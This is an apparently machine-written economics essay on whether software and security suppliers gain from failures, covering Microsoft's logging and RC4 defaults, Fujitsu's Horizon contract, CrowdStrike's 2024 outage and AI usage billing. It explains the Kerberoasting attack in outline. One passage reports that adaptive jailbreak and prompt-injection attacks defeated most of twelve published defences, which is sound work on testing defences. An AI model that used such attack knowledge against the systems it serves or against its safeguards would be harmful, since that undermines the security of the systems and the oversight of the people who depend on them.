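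This concession shows that publicity and government pressure can make a supplier drop a charge even if its customers have no alternative supplier. It cost Microsoft fairly little, since the log was one feature of a premium package that the company still sells.

Microsoft went further in November 2023 with its Secure Future Initiative, an overhaul of how it builds and runs its products. In May 2024 it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals, and that September it reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should reward a neglected task in this way if it can measure the task. Joyce (2024), a member of the panel, credited the company with significant work on old technical problems in the post *Cyber Safety Review Board*.

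Serious attacks have continued. Security Boulevard's *Wyden Asks FTC to Investigate Microsoft's 'Gross Cybersecurity Negligence'* describes how hackers linked to China used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to steal information from government agencies and companies in 2025. We can't tell from a few large attacks whether the overhaul failed, because hackers would keep attacking such widely used software even if it had half as many flaws.

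### Wyden's case against Microsoft

Wyden (2023) complained soon after the email break-in that Microsoft had profited from an earlier one. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian hackers stole similar keys from customers who ran Microsoft's identity software on their own servers. The software didn't warn administrators by default when somebody took a key, although Microsoft had known since 2017 that hackers could do this unnoticed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told senators that "[t]hose who want the best security should move to the cloud." Wyden put the company's cloud security revenue at over $20 billion a year.

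That is about 9 percent of the $212 billion Microsoft took in during the year to June 2023, but it overstates the income from Microsoft's own flaws, because the company's security products also guard against stolen passwords, careless staff and weaknesses in other companies' software. Smith's advice may have been sound for small organisations that can't guard their own servers, but it looked worse two years later, when hackers used a stolen key to get into the cloud service.

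The later letter, Wyden (2025), asked the Federal Trade Commission to hold Microsoft responsible for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Its main example was an attack on Ascension, a large American hospital group. In February 2024 a contractor using an Ascension laptop searched the web with Microsoft's Bing, clicked a malicious link and downloaded malware. The hackers then gained administrator privileges on the server that manages Ascension's user accounts, sent ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients.

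To gain those privileges, the hackers used a technique called Kerberoasting. When a user asks to connect to a service such as a database, Windows issues a ticket encrypted with a key derived from the password of the service's account. Any ordinary user can request a ticket, copy it and try passwords until one unlocks it. Each guess is fast if the ticket is encrypted with RC4, a method from the 1980s, while the newer standard, AES, requires thousands of rounds of calculation per guess. Windows supported both but didn't require AES by default.

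For example, suppose an attacker can make a billion guesses a second against RC4 and a million against AES. Trying every eight-character password made of random lower-case letters and digits would take about 47 minutes with RC4 and a month with AES. Trying every 14-character password would take nearly 200,000 years, even with RC4. This supports Microsoft's recommendation to use passwords of at least 14 characters. Wyden replied that Windows doesn't require them for administrators' accounts and that most organisations never change the default settings.

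Senator Ron Wyden's staff warned Microsoft about RC4 encryption in July 2024. That October the company published technical advice and announced an update to disable RC4, but it had not released the update when Wyden wrote to the FTC eleven months later. He compared Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims" and argued that customers like Ascension had no choice but to stay. *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft* (2025), from Wyden's office, adds that the company's security record has not affected its federal contracts.

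The letter's evidence supports a charge of neglect, because experts had warned about the dangerous default for more than a decade. It doesn't demonstrate the deliberate weakening that the comparison with an arsonist suggests. The letter also doesn't identify any add-on that Ascension bought, or failed to buy, because of RC4.

### Compatibility, and the slow end of RC4

Microsoft's defence was that switching RC4 off everywhere could break customers' systems, as App Developer Magazine's *Push for FTC to Investigate Microsoft* reports. Hospitals and factories often run old machines that can't use anything newer, so switching it off could cause other failures, such as hospital scanners that stop connecting. Microsoft told American Banker, in *Wyden demands FTC probe Microsoft for cyber 'negligence'*, that it would "gradually reduce the extent to which customers can use" RC4. It promised to turn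 RC4 off by default in new account systems on Windows Server 2025 from the first quarter of 2026.

That promise did little for existing customers like Ascension. In December 2025 Microsoft announced that by mid-2026 it would also change the default on existing servers, so that they would use RC4 only where an administrator had explicitly allowed it.

The company also said that RC4 made up less than 0.1 percent of its traffic. That weakens the compatibility defence, since few systems still seem to need RC4. It also offers little reassurance about safety, because an attacker can ask for an RC4 ticket even if nobody else uses them, as long as the server will issue one.

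The delay could have come from caution about old machines or from indifference. Customers will blame Microsoft the same day if they suffer an outage after an update, but if they suffer a break-in, they may blame their own staff or the hackers. Microsoft therefore had a reason to move slowly even if it expected no extra sales of security products.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission acknowledged Wyden's letter but declined to comment. It had already opened a separate antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI (Fortune, 2024). The investigation continued under the new administration, and rivals had complained that Microsoft bundled its office and security software with its cloud services (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the agency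 sent demands for information to at least half a dozen competitors in February 2026. These reports mention no charges.

The rivals' complaint conflicts with the review board's advice. Security companies lose sales if Microsoft includes protection in the basic price, while customers are exposed if it charges extra. According to GRC Report's *FTC Ramps Up Scrutiny of Microsoft's AI & Cloud Practices*, the agency is asking about security and identity tools in particular. If the FTC forced Microsoft to sell these tools separately, buyers would have more choice but might have to pay for protection they now get in the bundle. The FTC could avoid most of this conflict by treating safe defaults and basic logs as part of the product and limiting any ban on bundling to tools that rivals also sell.

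Free protection can also increase lock-in. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had offered federal agencies free upgrades to its premium security package after the SolarWinds attack, and that agencies found it hard to leave once the free period ended. John Lopatka, an antitrust scholar who once advised the Commission, saw a "very familiar pattern" in the company's conduct.

Two other sources of pressure have gone. A 20-year Commission order requiring Microsoft to maintain a security programme for its login service and similar products expired in December 2022, five months before the email break-in. The Homeland Security Department dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, so the board couldn't examine the SharePoint attacks.

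### What the Horizon contract paid for

The British Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. A company in the Fujitsu group developed it, and Fujitsu has maintained it since. The software sometimes showed that money was missing when none was. The Post Office held the subpostmasters, who run branches as independent businesses, liable for these shortfalls, and hundreds were wrongly convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting.

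Fujitsu's contract with the Post Office is one of the few for which outsiders can see what failures cost the supplier. Patterson (2024), a Fujitsu director, explains in *Fourth Corporate Witness Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, written for the public inquiry, that the 1999 version made Fujitsu pay for new releases that corrected defects. At the time of the statement, Fujitsu had not worked out who paid for them under the versions in force from the end of 2002. The Post Office could also claim damages if services such as the help desk or engineers' visits fell below agreed levels, and Fujitsu usually paid these as credits against its bills.

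In February 2006, a fault stopped 23,819 card payments and 31,464 other transactions, mostly phone top-ups. Fujitsu credited the Post Office £162,760, about £2.94 per failed transaction.

Fujitsu owed £150 for a wrong accounting record found after it had reached the Post Office's central systems, and £100 for one found earlier. It owed nothing if it corrected the error within five working days. A wrong record therefore cost Fujitsu more than a failed payment, but the sum covered only the Post Office's cost of dealing with the error report, not the money subpostmasters had to pay to make up false shortfalls.

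Fujitsu's charges for February 2010 include £150 for a mismatch that occurred when a clerk pressed two particular buttons. The company listed the mismatch as a "known system issue". Suppose a permanent fix for a fault like that costs £100,000. If Fujitsu paid £150 per error, the fix would save it money only by preventing at least 667 errors. If Fujitsu also had to repay a £5,000 shortfall each time, the fix would save it money by preventing 20.

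### How Fujitsu handled known faults

Fujitsu had early warning about the quality of the code. A task force that examined the branch counter software in 1998 concluded that whoever wrote some of it had "no understanding of elementary mathematics", according to Computer Weekly. An internal audit record from 2000, which the inquiry examined, shows that managers chose to keep paying for maintenance rather than pay for a rewrite.

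That decision comes close to proving neglect, but it fits poorly with the theory that repair income was the cause. Fujitsu turned down the rewrite even though the contract then in force required it to pay for correcting any further defects. Managers may have misjudged how many defects would follow, or preferred small bills later to a large one at once.

Gerald Barnes, a Fujitsu developer, described a later choice of the same kind. Clerks could not tell when a fault in the old system had occurred, although Fujitsu's technicians could see it in their logs. According to Computing's *Post Office inquiry told that fixing bugs was too costly*, Fujitsu at first left the fault alone because it was rare, and fixed it once the Post Office made it a higher priority. By then it had affected 195 branches. Barnes said that a thorough rewrite of the error handling would have been "uneconomic" because a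 new version of Horizon was about to replace the old one.

The five-day rule gave Fujitsu a reason to correct wrong records quickly, whether or not it repaired the underlying fault. Its support staff could change branch data remotely. Patterson acknowledges evidence from former staff that they could depart from documented procedures undetected, that some changes left no audit trail, and that a mistake could affect a branch's accounts. Courts relied on those accounts as evidence against subpostmasters, so a quick correction could cause harm that neither company bore.

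The two companies also argued at length over small penalties, taking about three years to settle two disputed incidents for £9,075. After a failure stopped branches from processing pension books for a morning in November 2001, the Post Office claimed £22,236 and accepted £14,657 in 2003. Managers evidently cared about penalties, but the correspondence does not show that anyone left a fault in place to earn repair fees, or that a particular penalty led to a particular repair. Fujitsu's financial records from before 2003 are incomplete, and the company could not match every credit to its incident.

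The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the national launch that Horizon could produce false data. The inquiry's *Introduction* reaches a similar finding about the 2010 version and adds that Post Office employees knew too. The Post Office had access to much of the information and kept blaming its subpostmasters, which undermines the usual explanation that suppliers neglect faults because the buyer can't see them. Pressure from the buyer does little to make software more robust if the buyer can make somebody else pay for the failures.

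### What Horizon has cost Fujitsu

Lock-in protected Fujitsu's income after the Horizon scandal became public. The Post Office asked for a five-year extension worth up to £180 million because its branches could not operate without the system, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. Fujitsu was reluctant to continue unless the Post Office had a workable plan to replace Horizon. The Post Office then agreed to pay up to £72 million for the year from April 2025, according to a column in The Independent. In June 2026, it had still not signed the contract to replace the counter software, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

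Other customers have been freer to react. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that Fujitsu was losing government work and that private companies were avoiding it to protect their own reputations. Fujitsu had also promised to stop bidding for public contracts, although Computer Weekly found that it had told staff how to bid through partners. Fujitsu therefore lost some business because of its conduct, but only many years after the first convictions and mostly from buyers that Horizon had not harmed.

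Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, put compensation at more than £1.7 billion in October, with 87 percent of claims settled. The total is over ten thousand times Fujitsu's credit for the 2006 failure. Fujitsu has accepted that it should contribute, but in June 2026 MPs were still urging it to make an interim payment immediately, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. When a House of Commons committee asked why Fujitsu had set no money aside, the company's director said it did not know the exact sum.

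The Horizon case supports the charge of neglect. Fujitsu was not selling the Post Office separate protection from Horizon's errors, and the evidence does not suggest that it introduced faults on purpose. It earned money from running a system that the Post Office couldn't replace, so its income did not depend on defects continuing to appear.

### Evidence about motive

The most useful Microsoft documents would explain why managers put the email log in the premium package. If they rejected a proposal to include it for everyone because they feared losing upgrades, that would connect the neglect to failure revenue, whereas concern about storage costs would not. Internal tests of RC4 would also help, since they should show how many customers' systems would have broken and when Microsoft knew. The Commission has the power to demand such documents.

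Some evidence about motive points to income from a government contract rather than from selling protection. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that managers put off dealing with the weakness that hackers later used in the SolarWinds attack, partly because they feared that disclosing it would lose them a large government contract. Microsoft replied that several reviews had supported its assessment of the problem. If Harris is right, the prospect of punishment by a buyer gave managers a reason to keep quiet, and customers would do better to reward suppliers that disclose flaws early.

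An analyst could compare how long customers on standard licences took to discover break-ins before and after September 2023, when Microsoft began to supply the logs free. Customers who already had the logs would be the comparison group. If discovery became much faster only for customers on standard licences, the charge had been making them less safe. Sales of the premium package over the same period would show how much income depended on withholding the logs.

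The payment terms for Horizon from the end of 2002 are unclear. Fujitsu told the inquiry that it was still working out whether its charges covered the cost of correcting defects. If the Post Office began paying for corrections then, an analyst could check whether Fujitsu took longer to fix similar faults afterwards. The dates would come from Fujitsu's logs of known errors, which record when staff found each fault and what they did about it.

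## Can buyers tell whether a security product works?

The Post Office and many of Microsoft's customers knew about failures but could not easily leave. A company buying a security product may have several vendors to choose from but no good way to tell which would stop an attack. Reputation can discipline a vendor only if buyers can judge the quality of its products. Those who trust reputation point out that large buyers run trials, employ specialists and hear from other customers when a product fails. Sceptics reply that a trial shows whether a product is easy to use, but rarely whether it would stop a real attacker.

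### How an expert can cheat

Economists sort products by when buyers learn their quality. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and can judge a wine after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third category, credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. The seller is often the expert who tells the buyer what to buy, such as a doctor or a car mechanic.

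*How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* describes three ways an expert can cheat a customer. Overtreatment means supplying more than the customer needs, such as replacing car brakes that still work. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem. Overcharging means billing for a better service than the customer received, such as charging for a new part after repairing the old one. A security vendor can cheat in all three ways, by selling a small firm tools meant for a bank, leaving alerts unread overnight, or charging for senior analysts while trainees do the work.

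*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the conditions under which markets deter cheating. One is that the seller earns the same margin on every option and customers can check which one they received. A garage that makes €20 on either a repair or a replacement has no reason to recommend the wrong one, but a software vendor with a higher margin on its premium security package has a reason to recommend it to customers who don't need it. Winand Emons argued in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that buyers can work out sellers' incentives from prices and market shares, so honest markets are possible even if nobody can judge the work. This is hard for security buyers, who rarely know a vendor's margins.

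In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested several protections for buyers in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for insufficient treatment helped a great deal. Letting buyers check which treatment they had received and letting sellers build a reputation each helped little. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable. Buyers in the experiment learned after each purchase whether the seller had solved their problem, but security buyers often don't.

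### What repair shops charged when insurance paid

The same research group studied how real computer repair shops behaved when someone else would pay the customer's bill, in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter). They took identical computers to 61 shops, chosen at random from 251 in Austria. Each computer had one deliberate fault, a destroyed memory module, which normally takes at most half an hour to fix. The researchers told some shops that they would pay the bill themselves and needed a receipt, and told the others that they needed the receipt because insurance would cover the cost.

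The shops fixed 58 of the 61 computers. According to the University of Cologne's *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), the average bill was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it, 83 percent more. Shops that listed their hours billed an average of 33 minutes to uninsured customers and 61 minutes to insured ones, and the extra labour accounted for about 70 percent of the extra cost. Five shops also carried out useless repairs for insured customers, and those bills averaged €200.58.

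The researchers then asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more. Most chose the explanation that these customers care less about the cost because a third party pays. The researchers call this "second degree moral hazard", because the insurance changes the seller's behaviour as well as the buyer's.

This is direct evidence that repairers respond to who pays the bill, since the two groups of customers differed only in what they said about insurance. It does not show that repair income affects design, because the shops had not made the computers. Nearly every shop got the computer to start, which customers could check, but the shops overcharged for labour, which customers could not see. A security provider does most of its work out of the customer's sight, so it can more easily do too little as well as charge too much.

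Extra information did little to help customers in later experiments. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* that customers who brought a correct diagnosis from the internet paid no less, and that an incorrect diagnosis more than doubled the price. Online ratings did help to predict what a shop would charge. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) found in *On the value of second opinions* that showing a shop another expert's opinion neither improved the repairs nor lowered the price. Companies use similar information when they buy security products, including their own staff's guesses, other customers' reviews and a rival vendor's assessment.

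### Lemons or silver bullets

The computer scientist Ross Anderson applied this kind of reasoning to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), arguing that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology does. One of his arguments compares security products to the used cars in Akerlof's account, where bad cars, or lemons, drive good ones off the market. In a 2011 talk, he used encryption products as an example because buyers can't tell a good one from a poor one, according to a blogger's notes published as *The Economics of Security* (2012).

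Suppose a careful vendor needs $150,000 to supply a security product worth $200,000 to the buyer, and a careless one needs $60,000 to supply a product worth $80,000. If buyers cannot tell the vendors apart and think each is equally likely, they will pay up to $140,000, and the careful vendor will lose money on every sale. Unlike the owner of a good car, the vendor can stay in the market by cutting its testing budget. Critics of failure revenue describe the same neglect, but here it occurs without any repair income.

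Anderson and Moore later wrote that many software markets have aspects of a lemons market. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, disagrees, arguing that security vendors, unlike the owner of a used car, are as ill-informed as their customers. It calls the result a market for "silver bullets". The post cites a survey commissioned by Microsoft and the security firm RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Because the survey questioned only buyers, it supports the claim that buyers cannot tell how well their security works, which both sides accept, but not the claim that vendors cannot tell either.

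The disagreement over whether vendors know how good their products are affects which remedy would work. If they know, warranties can reveal the quality to buyers, as they can for machines. If they don't, somebody has to measure the products first. Blame also depends on what vendors know, because a vendor that can't tell whether its product works is not deliberately weakening it, though it may be neglecting to find out.

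CrowdStrike, a large American security company, offers customers of its managed service a limited warranty that covers some of the costs of a breach. It has insured itself against claims, so the insurer bears much of the cost if the product fails. This makes the warranty weaker evidence that the product works. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report it filed in March 2026, says its warranties and similar promises have not led to any material costs. Either few of these customers suffer breaches or few breaches meet the warranty's conditions.

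### Paying one firm to prevent breaches and to find them

Many companies hire an outside firm, called a managed security service provider, to run their defences. Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, compared the terms of eight such providers. Most refunded only part of the fee after a failure. Dell SecureWorks credited one-thirtieth of the monthly charge, CenturyLink two days' charge, and BT no more than half a month's. IBM agreed in advance on a sum it would pay, but only for its premium prevention service. Under Dell SecureWorks's terms, a client paying $30,000 a month would receive a $1,000 credit, however much the breach cost.

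A larger refund would give the provider more reason to take care and the client less, but protection depends on both of them taking care. In 2013 the retailer Target lost more than 100 million customer records, although its vendor, FireEye, had apparently detected the attack and warned Target.

*Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013) showed that the usual refund contracts can't give both a security provider and its client enough reason to do their part in preventing breaches. For example, suppose a breach would cost the client $10 million, and the client and the provider can each spend $60,000 on work that cuts the chance of a breach by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $100,000 on average, so the provider will do its part only if it has to pay at least 60 percent of the loss, and the client only if it still bears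 at least 60 percent itself. No refund satisfies both conditions, because the two shares would add up to at least 120 percent of the loss.

They recommend a contract that includes the provider's other clients, so that after a breach the provider still pays, but the money can go to clients that were not breached. In the example, the provider and the breached client could then each face the full $10 million, and both would do the extra work. Hui and colleagues found no such arrangement in the contracts they surveyed, and think it would be hard to negotiate because a provider would have to compensate companies that had nothing to do with the incident. The provider and the breached client would also both gain by keeping the breach secret.

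Hui and colleagues propose making the client's compensation depend on its own conduct. In one version, the client is compensated only if its effort met an agreed threshold, and in the other, compensation rises with its effort. Both can lead to the best level of effort if someone can check after a breach what the client did. The threshold version works better when that check is inaccurate. Both versions do better than Lee's contract if the provider's payment is capped.

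All these contracts need someone to notice the breach, and the provider may prefer not to. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan showed in *Outsourcing Information Security* (2014) that a provider hired for both prevention and detection has a significant disincentive to detect breaches, because each one it finds counts against its own prevention work. Suppose a client has a 10 percent chance of a breach each year, and the provider owes it $500,000 for each one found. Hiring better analysts would raise the share of breaches found from 50 percent to 90 percent, but it would also add $20,000 a year to the provider's expected penalties, on top of the analysts' salaries.

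Some security experts advise hiring separate firms for prevention and detection, so that the detection firm has no failure of its own to hide. Cezar and colleagues found that this can be worse than hiring one firm, because the interests of the client and the two firms no longer align and the client loses the benefit of one firm doing two jobs that support each other. For instance, the people who set up a network's defences know what its normal traffic looks like, which helps with detection. Cezar and colleagues propose a third contract that does better than either arrangement in several respects.

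A client can also give the provider less reason to hide breaches by charging more for those that somebody else discovers. Suppose the provider owes $500,000 for a breach it reports and $2 million for one it missed and an outsider found. If outsiders find 60 percent of missed breaches, each miss costs the provider $1.2 million on average, so finding and reporting the breach is cheaper. These penalties are far larger than the refunds in the contracts that Hui and colleagues surveyed.

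These papers derive the incentives mathematically. They give good reason to distrust a provider's own count of the breaches it missed, but they do not measure how often real providers hide breaches.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Reputation should work best when everybody can see the failure, as they could on July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, its main security product, that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where it can watch for attacks, and an error there can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike found that the update used 21 input fields while the existing code supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

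CrowdStrike had not released this update in stages. Security vendors have good reason to hurry, because delays leave customers exposed to new attacks, but testing on a few machines takes little time. Delta Air Lines sued, and according to Gizmodo, the judge noted Delta's claim that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. It puts its losses at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to lose its case or recover at most a few million dollars, according to 2LT International News. A $5 million recovery would cover 1 percent of Delta's net loss. Most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management, a trade magazine.

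Delta can get past a cap by proving gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In May 2025 the judge let that claim proceed, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She also allowed a claim of computer trespass, but dismissed the part of the fraud claim about statements made before the companies' June 2022 contract. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

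CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. United Airlines' faster recovery gives this some support, since United was fully back online by the morning of July 22, while Delta's disruption continued well into that week. But Delta's slow recovery affects the size of its loss, not whether CrowdStrike should have tested the update.

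The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026. By then the dismissal of the investors' lawsuit was final. CrowdStrike announced that a judge had also dismissed the passengers' lawsuit because federal airline law overrides state claims about airline services, and the passengers had appealed. The US government also investigated Delta over the disruption but has closed the inquiry, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

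### Who paid for it

CrowdStrike recorded $177.8 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance. The total includes legal fees but not the extras it gave customers to keep them. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's expenses were about 3 percent of that.

Customers and their insurers bore most of the rest. United had to absorb the first $50 million before its main cyber policy applied, according to Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*. Homesite, one of its other insurers, asked a court in July 2026 to rule that it owed United nothing, alleging that the airline had already recovered some of the money from third parties. United responded by suing over Homesite's $5 million share, and says every other insurer in the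 programme paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

CrowdStrike earned no repair fees from the outage (m = 0 in the small model of the supplier's choice), so failure revenue does not explain why it skipped a cheap precaution. A better explanation is that the contract kept l low, so CrowdStrike expected to bear only a small share of the loss.

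### What customers did next

Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage, and the company reported that it kept 97 percent of its existing subscription revenue in the following quarter. Two years later, in the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $1.58 billion, up 28 percent on the year before. The yearly value of its subscriptions reached $6.26 billion, and it added a record amount of new business, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

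Lock-in may explain part of this, since a large company would have to replace Falcon on every machine and retrain its security staff. Customers who think Falcon stops attackers well may also have sensibly decided not to drop it over one mistake that CrowdStrike has corrected. The company began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. The sales figures are consistent with both explanations, and also with buyers not knowing whether a rival would protect them better.

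CrowdStrike's renewal records could help to separate these explanations. The faulty update crashed only Windows machines, so customers that ran Falcon mainly on Mac or Linux were barely affected. If they renewed at the same rate as customers that ran it mainly on Windows, even a very public failure had little effect on customers' loyalty.

### How buyers judge AI security products in 2026

Companies are now buying protection for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. CrowdStrike's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company's product for this, Falcon Guardian, had passed $100 million in yearly subscriptions within its first year, according to 24/7 Wall St. Buyers have even less evidence of whether these products work than they have for older security tools. Few have had an incident they could learn from, and the vendor can change the AI model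 inside the product after the buyer has tested it. Some AI developers also sell security products, so a customer may depend on one company for both the agent and its protection.

Vendors cite rankings by market research firms as evidence of quality. CrowdStrike (2026) said in its August results that a 2026 Frost Radar report had named it a "Growth and Innovation Leader" in one type of cloud security. Growth shows that other companies bought the product, but those companies may have had no better information about its quality than the next buyer.

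Tests by the research organisation MITRE come closer to measuring protection. MITRE imitates the methods of known hacking groups and records which steps each product detects. But vendors can opt out, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did so for the 2025 round.

Even a good score on a fixed list of attacks can mislead buyers, because real attackers change their methods when one fails. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90 percent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

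A filter's headline block rate can mean little. If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts and an attacker can make 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. False alarms also matter. Suppose an agent handles a million messages a month, 100 of them malicious, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 5,000 false alarms and 99 real ones, so only about one alert in 50 will be an attack. A buyer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate and how the filter performs against an attacker who keeps trying.

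### Measurements that could settle the point

Security buyers could copy the repair-shop experiment. A client could hire testers to break into its network without warning the provider, and count how many break-ins the provider reports. If one client's provider reported 12 out of 20, the measured rate would be 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. A group of clients that pooled 1,000 tests could narrow the range to between 57 and 63 percent.

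Publishing test results may be harder than collecting them. In 2017 CrowdStrike went to court to stop a testing company, NSS Labs, from releasing an assessment of CrowdStrike's Falcon product. The judge refused to block the release, but the companies settled in 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew the results, saying that its testing had been incomplete and the results inaccurate. If that was right, the lawsuit corrected a bad test, but it also showed other testers that they might be sued for publishing an unfavourable result.

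Planted attacks measure detection, but a buyer wants fewer and less costly breaches. Insurers are well placed to study breaches because they see claims from thousands of companies. If 5 percent of one product's users suffer a serious breach each year and 4 percent of another's do, an insurer would need about 6,700 companies using each product to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would also have to separate the effect of the product from that of its users, since careful companies may prefer certain products. One way is for the insurer to offer a randomly chosen half of its clients a discount on a product and compare the claims of the two halves.

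Published detection rates would also make the argument about reputation testable. If vendors with poor scores then lost customers, that would mean buyers had been willing to switch and had lacked only the information about which products were bad. If renewals hardly changed, lack of information could no longer explain why customers stayed, and lock-in would be the likelier reason.

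## Do AI developers gain or lose when their systems err?

Unlike CrowdStrike, which guards other companies' software, the largest AI developers have begun to sell tools that find the damage done by their own systems. They also usually charge for the attempts those systems get wrong. Critics suspect that this revenue gives developers a reason to tolerate errors. The developers can reply that business customers may leave at short notice for a better model, and that a serious failure costs them more than they earn from retries.

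### Charging for failed attempts

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. About $13.1 billion of that, or 80 percent, came from businesses billed by usage. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that $13.1 billion paid for failed work. If the share were 10 percent, customers would have spent $1.3 billion on failures in six months.

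Suppose an AI service charges $2 an attempt and the customer retries until one succeeds. A finished task costs $4 on average if half the attempts succeed, and $2.50 if 80 percent do. The developer earns less per task with the better model, so its revenue rises only if customers bring more than 1.6 times as many tasks.

Customers may well bring that many tasks, because the bill is only part of what a failure costs them. If an employee also spends $10 worth of time noticing and undoing each failed attempt, the full cost of a finished task falls from $14 to $5. How many more tasks customers bring depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in tasks for each 1 percent fall in cost. A constant elasticity above 0.46 would raise the developer's revenue. If customers looked only at the bill, the elasticity would have to be above 1. The developer could also charge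 more for the better model. At 80 percent success, a price of $3.20 an attempt would bring the bill back to $4, if no rival undercut it.

The profit on a failed attempt also depends on whether the developer has spare computing capacity. Anthropic earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, so an attempt billed at $2 might cost it up to $1 to run. If demand exceeds capacity, a failed attempt uses computing time that another customer would have paid for, so it brings in no extra revenue. If machines are idle, another attempt costs the developer almost nothing to run, and the profit is close to the full $2.

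This could matter more in future, because Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing and must pay much of that even if its customers use little computing. If demand is lower than expected, the company will have a stronger financial reason to welcome retries than it had during the shortages of early 2026.

### What coding agents spend when they fail

The example is too simple in one respect, because failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) measured 35 successive releases of a coding agent, which used an average of 258,700 tokens on the tasks it solved and 697,700 on those it didn't, about 2.7 times as many. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four agents at fixing bugs and found that a failed repair cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as a successful one. Failures made up 87.7 percent of the total cost for Google's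 Gemini CLI, one of the four. Those agents ran on 2025 models, and current models fail less often.

If a successful attempt costs s and a failed one costs f, the average bill for a finished task is

bill = s + f × (1 − p)/p

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With s at $2 and f at 2.7 times that, or $5.40, the bill is $7.40 at 50 percent success and $3.35 at 80 percent. Demand would have to grow 2.2 times, instead of 1.6, for the improvement to raise revenue.

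The factor of 2.7 may be too high for this purpose, because it compares different tasks and the unsolved ones were probably harder. But difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the spending. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a review of this research, reports that token use depends only weakly on how hard experts think a task is, and that the extra tokens go on reopening the same files, retry loops and continuing to work after a solution already passes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), researchers ran agents several times on the same problem and found that the most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, but that spending more did not make success more likely.

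Over the 35 releases, the agent's success rate stayed flat while its token use rose. Newer releases had longer built-in instructions and took 18 percent more turns, and the agent resends the whole conversation at every turn. The researchers suggest that this explains the rise, although a critic of usage billing would expect the same pattern. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens, a ten-turn task uses 275,000 tokens and a twelve-turn task uses 390,000, so 20 percent more turns mean 42 percent more tokens. Developers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed, so the bill rises by less than the token count.

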